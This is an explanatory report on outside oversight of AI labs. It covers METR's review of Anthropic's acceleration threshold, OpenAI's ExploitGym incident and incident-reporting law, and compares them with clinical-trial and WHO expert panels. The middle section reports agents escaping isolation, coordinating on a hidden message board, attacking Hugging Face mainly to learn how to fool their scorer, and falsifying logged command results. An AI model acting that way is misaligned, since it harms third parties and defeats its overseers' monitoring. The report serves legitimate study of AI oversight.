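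METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed researchers on this question. The two collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. An outsider could hardly have made sense of the records in 11 weeks without such help, but it meant that METR relied partly on the company's experts to interpret the evidence against the company's August judgement.

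According to METR's *Updates* page, METR published a review of a different section of the August Risk Report on 20 October, while this work was still under way. That section covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, a risk that Anthropic had raised from very low to low. METR did not publish on research speed until 5 November, when it released two more documents. One reviewed the August report's section on automated research and assessed the models that existed in mid-July. The other measured how fast Anthropic was progressing by October.

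### How METR arrived at 1.9

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR estimates that the scores of successive Anthropic models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends heavily on models the public cannot use. METR included Model 2, which finished training in July, and two successors, Model 3 (August–September) and Model 4 (September–October), The Indian Express reported. Anthropic had published lower estimates of at least 1.5 in September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR said its figure was higher because it had added the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks that someone with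 only the public models could have argued that Anthropic made one large jump in the spring and otherwise progressed as before.

The ratio also depends on the date chosen for the change in growth. Anthropic's April estimates for its model Mythos Preview gave a ratio of 1.86 if growth changed with the release of Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it changed with Opus 4.6, a few months later. The later date left very few models after the change, so a single strong one could make the line look extremely steep. METR had several more months of data and three newer models, so its estimate depended less on any single model.

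METR was more cautious in its overall judgement than the index alone would suggest. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It limited this judgement to "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result. According to Infobae, METR said the index might exaggerate the change because it favours tasks that are easy to verify and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

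In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a broader case against relying on such tests. He argues that they select for tidy problems and that AI does much worse on the messy work people do. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts implied.

This is a serious objection to claims that AI will soon take over research. It weakens METR's ratio less, because METR used the same index for both periods. If test scores overstated ability by the same proportion before and after October 2025, the ratio would not change. To undermine the ratio, Naam would have to be right that the gap between tests and real work is widening, including at Anthropic. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, and he notes that Anthropic has not released data as detailed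 as OpenAI's.

METR published another study on 20 November, this time of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Outsiders can at least test public models themselves, unlike Models 2, 3 and 4.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR tried to rule out causes other than AI for Anthropic's acceleration. It was confident that training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, had not started growing faster. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess, though very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. AI had probably contributed less in late 2025, when METR thought other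 causes also played a large role.

Most of this contribution came from AI assisting human researchers. METR heard at Anthropic that autonomous AI work was not yet the main driver of research, although there were signs that it would soon become more important. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived.

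Anthropic's staff reported a far larger benefit from AI in informal polls on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

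Both numbers could be true. Suppose half the time on a project goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half goes to waiting for experiments that AI does not speed up. The whole project would then move only about 1.8 times as fast.

The evidence behind METR's 80 per cent figure is much harder to assess. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning for that figure from the public version. METR did list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They can partly check the benchmark ratio against the published scores, but they mostly have to trust METR on AI's share of the speed-up.

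### What METR concluded about July and about October

METR made three separate claims about danger, whether the July models had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's pace in the autumn. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject another.

| Claim | METR's view | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low | Agreed | Said so in August |
| Those models had crossed the threshold | Plausible | Did not believe so in August |
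| By October, abilities were improving about twice as fast as before | Likely, with a wide range | McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to say by how much |

The public evidence makes the claim about July plausible, but the October measurement does not prove it. That measurement includes two models that did not exist when the period covered by the August report ended. AI's share of the acceleration had also been growing, so AI was probably responsible for less of it in July than in October.

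Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in her own name. In November she wrote that, from METR's report and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as though the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She did not say that it had done so by mid-July.

METR also criticised how Anthropic had described its progress to the public. After reading the public August report, a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, so the private report's estimate and the size of any gap between it and the public wording are unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the private report contained a higher number,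 since METR may have based its criticism on the other data.

This criticism is in some ways more serious than the dispute about the threshold. People can reasonably disagree about a borderline measurement, but readers of the public report could not have known that an evaluator with better information would find its wording too mild. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for METR's full report and subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

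### Why both sides could be honest

The threshold is a ratio of 2, and METR measured 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the true ratio is equally likely to be above or below 1.9, and the probabilities above 1.9 follow a log-normal curve (a common choice for ratios), there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it did not believe it had crossed the threshold, even if METR truthfully said that Anthropic plausibly had.

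Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold also depends on what the definition counts. If it counts only the speed-up caused by AI, and AI causes 80 per cent of the extra speed, the total ratio has to reach 2.25, because 80 per cent of the extra 1.25 equals 1. The chance of that is about 20 per cent. But Anthropic already had some AI assistance during METR's comparison period. If that assistance was making the company 10 per cent faster, a measured ratio of 1.9 means it was moving at 2.09 times its speed without AI, which is above the threshold.

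These figures are rough and concern the year to October, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds for July. They show that two careful people could look at the same chart and disagree because they interpreted a phrase in the policy differently. More data would narrow the interval but would not settle which earlier period Anthropic meant or how much of the acceleration AI had to cause.

Part of the disagreement is about what to do when nobody knows whether the threshold has been crossed. Under Anthropic's "if we determine" wording, it does not count as crossed while the company is uncertain. A policy could instead treat it as crossed until the company can rule that out. The argument for this second approach is strong for an early warning threshold, because preparing too soon wastes some money and effort, whereas preparing too late may leave a powerful model poorly guarded. But under it,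 a company with good safeguards would have to act on every wide confidence interval, and might respond by measuring less.

METR's staff also disagreed among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's surprise is modest evidence for METR's finding, since its researchers do not seem to have set out to find it.

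### How Anthropic replied

McCandlish replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had reached them completely independently. He did not say whether the August judgement had been wrong. According to ETV Bharat, he promised that "in the coming weeks" Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, including where it stood against its policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

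Anthropic answered part of this five days later, when it said in its 10 November filing that it had met the threshold and was evaluating the implications. That statement is not by itself an admission that the company had met the threshold by July. Anthropic also decided to delay training its next frontier model until January, which is the kind of step McCandlish had promised. It is unconfirmed whether, by 4 December, the company had published the promised analysis or announced a fuller set of new safeguards.

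Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had the final word on the August report, and no rule required them to change their minds because METR disagreed. Copies of the same Associated Press story differ on whether McCandlish was one of the two. NDTV's version calls him the Responsible Scaling Officer, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* calls him chief architect.

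METR's review of the research section came out 83 days after Anthropic published the August report, so the two executives did not have to consider it until the next Risk Report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review but had not done so by August, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. In an earlier commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The events of November fit that description fairly well, because Anthropic said it had crossed its own threshold before it said what would follow.

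It is hard to tell how much METR influenced the filing, which came only five days after its finding. A public finding from a respected evaluator would have made it awkward for Anthropic to stay silent. But Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion that month without METR. It had the same data and nearly three more months of progress since its August report, and its published estimates were already approaching 2. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to describe its position carefully.

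### The 113-day delay

METR published its judgement of the July models 113 days after 15 July, the end of the period covered by the August report. METR began its assessment 28 days after that date. The work inside Anthropic took 78 days, and METR published 7 days later.

Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 before METR published, so the judgement concerned models that the company had already surpassed twice. If research was moving at twice its earlier pace, Anthropic made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in 226.

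Some of the delay improved the estimate. Models 3 and 4 helped raise it from 1.7 to 1.9, and METR could not have measured them in August because they were not finished. A report after three weeks would have had a wider interval and given Anthropic more reason to dismiss it. But METR could have told the company privately that the threshold was in doubt long before it was ready to publish 100 pages. It is unconfirmed whether it did. Anthropic could have used the time to start on the security and monitoring that the threshold requires, since those would be useful even if the final ratio turned out to be 1.7.

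## How fast developers contain incidents and how fast outsiders judge them

METR took 113 days to publish its judgement of Anthropic's July models, but an attack can be over much sooner. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack and told the public.

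### The steps of incident response

The main steps of incident response are to detect the event, contain it, investigate it, notify the people it affects, and recover. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to present these steps as a cycle that ended with a review of lessons learned. NIST dropped that model in its current guidance, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 of April 2025. It now advises organisations to start fixing weaknesses before an incident is over, because incidents happen often and recovery can take a long time.

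Suppose a monitor at Halden reports at 3 a.m. that one of the developer's agents is connecting to a stranger's server. The engineer on call stops the job and cuts its network access before she knows why it happened. She keeps the logs, and in the morning her colleagues use them to find out what the agent reached and whether other agents did the same. Halden tells the server's owner, who may need to replace passwords, and restarts the work after closing the route the agent used.

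NIST advises organisations to write down which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Without such a rule, Halden's engineer would have to wake the chief executive, who might reasonably ask for evidence that the engineer could not produce until noon. As with OpenAI's Control Room, a company can safely grant this authority in advance because a mistaken stop does little harm. Restarting deserves more caution because restarting too early exposes other people to the same danger again. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was slow to stop and then restarted quickly.

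### The warning signs before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a shared software service, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the message board too, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

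The agents' activity knocked out the software service on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this history as a failure both to notice signs and to act on them. The failure to act seems more important. One team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance in early July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

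### The attack and the response

The main dates, drawn from OpenAI's report and the outside investigation, are as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Event | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 13 July | Containment by the victim | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access | 2 |
| 16 July | Disclosure by the victim | Hugging Face announces the attack | 5 |
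| 19 July | Detection and first containment at OpenAI | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping ExploitGym runs | 8 |
| 20 July | Notice | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | Disclosure by OpenAI | OpenAI announces its role | 10 |
| 29 July | Further containment | OpenAI shuts down another copy from the same model family | 18 |
| 26 August | Outside findings | METR and Redwood researchers publish their report | 46 |

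Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first turned to frontier models for the analysis, but safeguards meant to hinder attackers blocked work on malicious software, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It then used GLM, a Chinese family of models. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

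OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Hugging Face had said that an autonomous AI agent system was behind the attack. OpenAI was running thousands of hacking agents and had already caught some of them on the internet, so it had good reason to check its own logs.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into the company's own systems. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys. Some of the agents had regained administrator access with material left behind by the agents in the earlier attack.

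Responders discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the same outside storage account. Neither company could easily have established the connection alone, so telling a possible victim early helped OpenAI investigate as well as helping Hugging Face protect itself.

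It is unconfirmed how quickly Anthropic detected and contained its own agents' attacks on other organisations in 2026, or when it told the victims. The timing of OpenAI's response to an agent that reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is also unconfirmed. Neither case can therefore show whether OpenAI's delay over Hugging Face was typical.

### What the outside investigators added

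On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR employees and a Redwood researcher. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended and on the same day as OpenAI's own. OpenAI drew on their work for its report, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

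They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's account described the message board and identified the two models involved, but did not give these totals.

The investigators also changed the explanation for the attack. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report gives much the same aim. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer (the program that marked their work) or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, so most had both motives. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records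 for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents found a way to cheat within four hours, according to a short summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title. OpenAI had not set up a check on how the agents got their answers, but they believed the scorer would run one, and hundreds of them joined an attack on another company largely in the hope of learning how to fool it.

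This finding affects which precautions would help. If agents aim only to get answers, a developer can make attacks less likely by keeping the answers off the internet. If they aim to deceive whoever marks their work, they might attack any organisation they expect to have details of the marking.

The two reports appear to conflict over whether agents altered the records of their own actions. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their collection, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of a command. These falsifications were small and obvious tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report says so. This matters for containment because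 a monitor that relies on a false record may never raise an alarm.

The investigators found no agent that told a human what was going on, though they found between three and six that considered it. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It agreed with the investigators on seven questions about the agents and their behaviour, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the test itself had contributed to the problem. The agreement excluded the warning signs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July and how the behaviour had developed in training. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators therefore could not judge whether OpenAI had responded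 fast enough. The public knows about the decision not to stop the run on 27 June because OpenAI disclosed it.

The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use that model either, because the company had cut off access to it after the attack.

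OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the investigation's scope and general terms, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Under METR's usual terms, they worked unpaid, with free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had misled them.

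They also disclosed that they had worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They wrote that this worry influenced some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

METR has asked for much more access than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents cheating, escaping test environments or acting against their users' intentions. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators could describe the agents' actions in detail, but they could not describe how OpenAI had trained a model that would act this way.

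### Who could end the pauses

OpenAI widened its pause in stages. It began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked new ones the next day. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work using the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. Four days later it had to shut down another copy from the family that it had since identified, so containment also requires an accurate list of running models.

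OpenAI's report doesn't name who ordered these steps, but it says the response teams reported regularly to executive leadership. Its planned reforms include clarifying who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. This suggests that staff had not always known who could make these decisions.

The pauses had no fixed end date. OpenAI decides separately whether each piece of work can resume and sets conditions on network access, instructions to the model, monitoring and review. According to the report, ExploitGym is still disabled. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee reviewed the repairs. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked OpenAI's understanding of the incident and helped identify improvements. But OpenAI does not describe any outsider approving a restart, and METR and Redwood's researchers had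 no mandate to assess the repairs.

OpenAI later paused work on Astra and suspended training of its most capable models. It is unconfirmed whether outsiders had a say in when that work resumed. Anthropic delayed a training run, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. It is also unconfirmed who ordered any pause after Anthropic's own agents attacked other organisations, and who decided to end it.

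OpenAI's monitors now read models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to have them notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. The most useful change is that OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Teams therefore face the same burden of proof during an incident as they do in a safety case for training.

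Under that rule, the 27 June run should probably have stopped. Responders had confirmed that agents were scanning the network and using an improvised message board, so they had little basis for calling the alert false. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the outside investigators did not test that claim. An alert on 10 July would have helped only if the person who received it had taken it more seriously than the on-call staff did in June.

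### The reporting deadlines

A developer that discovers a serious incident may also have to tell the authorities. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

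| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
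| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California's SB 53, urgent cases | The developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's summary | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

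The EU code also calls for updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and for a final report within 60 days after that.

OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July. If each rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to New York by 23 July, the AI Office by 25 July and California by 4 August. It told the public on 21 July, before all three deadlines. Whether it also filed formal reports is unconfirmed.

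The California rule may not have covered the attack. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did falsify some records, but they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that met the definition.

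These reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, not when the attack begins. If OpenAI had taken until September to discover its agents' role, its reports would not have been due until then, and Hugging Face would have kept looking for an unknown attacker in the meantime. The deadlines prevent a company from keeping a known incident quiet, but they do little to make it look for incidents. A company with poor monitoring has longer before it must report anything.

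New York's law could reduce this problem, depending on its wording. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also started the clock once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The governor's later summary of the amended law refers only to "determining" that one had. The final text's wording is unconfirmed. A reasonable-belief test would let a regulator ask what OpenAI's responders already knew on 27 June or 5 July, whereas a company can delay a determination by continuing to investigate.

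The reports also go to officials, not to outside expert bodies. California exempts them from its public records law, so METR could not obtain one with a records request. An evaluator who wants to learn from an incident still needs the developer to invite them or a regulator to share what it has.

### Are outsiders really slower?

OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert arrived on 19 July, faster than any outside panel could have. But a team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission around 26 May, about 46 days before the attack began. The outside investigators published 46 days after the attack began, so OpenAI took at least as long to act on its first warning sign as they took to explain the attack.

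Hugging Face was faster than either of them. It had cut off the agents by 13 July, although it had no access to OpenAI's systems and did not know whose agents they were. It had the advantage of watching its own servers, where the harm was happening. Victims, suppliers and internet companies may often see a runaway agent before its developer does, and they need someone to call even when, like Hugging Face, they don't know who the developer is.

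The outside investigators were also quicker than their publication date suggests. They arrived on the evening of 29 July and gave OpenAI a first draft on 1 August. They had received only about 285 transcripts and could not tell how much was missing, which seriously weakened the draft. OpenAI later calculated that this set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The investigators received a nearly complete set on their third visit, in mid-August, and only then discovered that agents had falsified some of their records. They submitted the expanded report on 19 August and spent most of the following week exchanging edits and redactions with OpenAI.

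A three-day draft could support a temporary restriction but would have missed one of the most worrying findings. Much of the remaining delay came from incomplete data and OpenAI's review. The company could shorten both delays next time by preparing a full set of records as soon as it suspects an incident and agreeing in advance on what it may redact.

Even a much faster investigation would have come too late to contain this attack, because OpenAI had stopped using the main model four days before the investigators arrived. But ExploitGym was still disabled when they published, and a company that has stopped a dangerous test can usually wait a few weeks before running it again. The investigators were therefore fast enough to advise on whether to restart it, although OpenAI had not asked them to.

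## How medicine and public health act on expert panels' warnings

Many clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who examine the results so far and advise the organisers to continue, change or stop the trial. Similarly, an Emergency Committee advises the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) on outbreaks. Neither committee can enforce its advice. Trial organisers still have strong reasons to follow it, but governments often disregard WHO's recommendations.

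### How a data monitoring committee works

A sponsor is the company, university or agency responsible for a trial. The sponsor convenes the data monitoring committee, which must be independent of the sponsor, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024). Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that US rules require a committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. Many other trials have one by choice.

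CAIRO6 is a trial of chemotherapy for patients having surgery for advanced bowel cancer. Its committee consists of a surgeon, a cancer specialist and a statistician. The trial's protocol, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC*, schedules reviews after 80, 160 and 240 patients and specifies some of the grounds for stopping. The trial ends at the first review if surgeons could complete the operation in fewer than half of the patients assigned to chemotherapy, or if major complications were at least 20 per cent higher in that group than in the comparison group.

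Committees usually work under a charter, agreed before the results come in, that covers when they meet, what they see and whom they advise. Some charters leave more to judgement than others. In RESTART, a trial of blood-thinning drugs after a stroke caused by bleeding, the committee looks for "proof beyond reasonable doubt" and for evidence likely to change how doctors treat patients (*The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*). Charters can also provide for urgent cases. The committee in *CompARE*, a throat cancer trial, can hold an emergency meeting over a safety problem. In a 2026 trial of plant-based diets during chemotherapy, the committee can recommend a temporary suspension, and its charter sets out how to escalate a serious concern (*Efficacy of a plant-based diet on FOLFOX chemotherapy-induced gastrointestinal toxicity*).

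A trial's monitoring committee often knows more than the people it advises. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the steering committee that runs the trial learns only whether the monitors recommend continuing and never sees the interim results. If doctors knew that one treatment was ahead, they might stop enrolling patients or start treating them differently, even though an early lead is often luck.

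The steering committee still makes the final decision, but in CAIRO6 it must send the monitors' reports to an ethics committee and tell that committee if it does not fully follow the monitors' advice. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises monitors to state their recommendations clearly and keep minutes, which the agency can request after the trial. These records would make it hard for a sponsor that rejects a warning to deny having received it.

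### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Statisticians measure the difference between two groups in standard errors, a unit that reflects how much the difference would vary by chance. By convention, a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors counts as significant, because a useless treatment would produce one that large only 5 per cent of the time.

That 5 per cent applies to a single look at the data. A committee that takes five evenly spaced looks has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, nearly three times what it intended. The chance would be about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵) if the looks were independent, but it is lower because each look includes the data from earlier ones.

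O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, a widely used solution, require much stronger evidence at the start than at the end. For K evenly spaced looks, the boundary at look k is c × √(K/k) standard errors, where c keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. With five looks, c is 2.04. The table applies boundary values from University of Athens course notes to an invented trial of 500 patients, half of them on a new drug. At every look, 40 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other have died.

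| Look | Patients so far | Boundary (standard errors) | Equivalent p-value | Difference in the invented trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 0.0012 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 0.0084 | 3.78 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 0.0226 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 0.0414 | 4.88 |

A committee using the ordinary 1.96 rule would stop this trial after 100 patients. Under O'Brien–Fleming, it would wait until the third look, by which time a difference due to luck would probably have shrunk. The trial would need only about 3 per cent more patients than one with a single look. RESTART's committee uses a simpler rule, under which a difference must be at least three standard errors before it might justify stopping early. This threshold is strict enough that the number of looks hardly matters.

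This caution means that more patients receive the worse treatment while the committee waits. Trials therefore often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. Suppose CAIRO6 had 40 patients in each group at its first review, with major complications in 40 per cent of the chemotherapy group and 20 per cent of the other. That difference would be enough to end the trial, even though it is about 1.95 standard errors, less than half the first O'Brien–Fleming boundary.

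### A trial that stopped early

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo (University of Washington, 2023). In April 1989 its monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, and the US government institute that sponsored the trial agreed.

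After an average of ten months in the trial, 56 of the 730 patients taking either drug had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebo (3.0 per cent). The difference was about 3.9 standard errors. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine.

Without the placebo group, doctors might never have noticed the problem. Heart attack survivors are at high risk of death even without the drugs, so a doctor who lost one would have blamed the disease. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, so they would have looked successful in a trial that measured only heartbeats.

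### Do sponsors follow the advice?

How often sponsors reject a committee's advice is unconfirmed. Most advice is easy to follow. For example, ATHENIAN's monitors recommended continuing the trial in May 2023 and October 2025, which required no changes. The heart drug trial is better evidence that sponsors follow advice because what the board recommended contradicted common medical practice, although the sponsor was a public institute that did not sell the drugs.

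A dispute in 2021 showed how monitors can respond when they think a company is misleading the public. On 22 March AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79 per cent effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring board had seen more recent results and told the company and US health officials that the announcement might rest on outdated data. A US government institute made the concern public within hours, and by 25 March AstraZeneca had published a revised figure of 76 per cent. By comparison, METR's criticism of the wording in Anthropic's August Risk Report became public after 83 days.

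The board had two advantages over METR. It could take its concern to officials already involved in the trial, and AstraZeneca needed FDA approval to sell the vaccine in the United States. A drug company that overrides its monitoring committee must expect the FDA to read the committee's minutes when the company seeks approval. Much of a committee's influence probably comes from the FDA's power to make that decision.

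### Who declares an international health emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the international spread of disease, only WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

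The Director-General convenes the Emergency Committee and chooses its members from a roster of experts. The committee advises on whether the event meets the criteria for an emergency and on temporary recommendations to governments. The Director-General must also consult the affected country. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), if the two agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General can consult the committee on the recommendations alone. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General must also ask the committee whether the event is an emergency.

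Directors-General have nearly always followed the committee's advice on whether to declare an emergency. The clearest exception came in July 2022, when Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox even though nine members opposed it and six supported it. The panel's division did not prevent a decision because one person had the authority to make it.

### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

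Critics accused WHO of declaring both emergencies too late, but the delays arose at different steps. For Ebola, the delay came before WHO formally consulted its Emergency Committee. WHO reported Guinea's outbreak in March 2014, and in June Médecins Sans Frontières, a charity treating many of the patients, warned that the epidemic was out of control. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not convene the committee until 6 August. Its members agreed unanimously that the outbreak was an emergency, and she declared one on 8 August. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people, and an independent panel that reviewed WHO's response in 2015 found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration.

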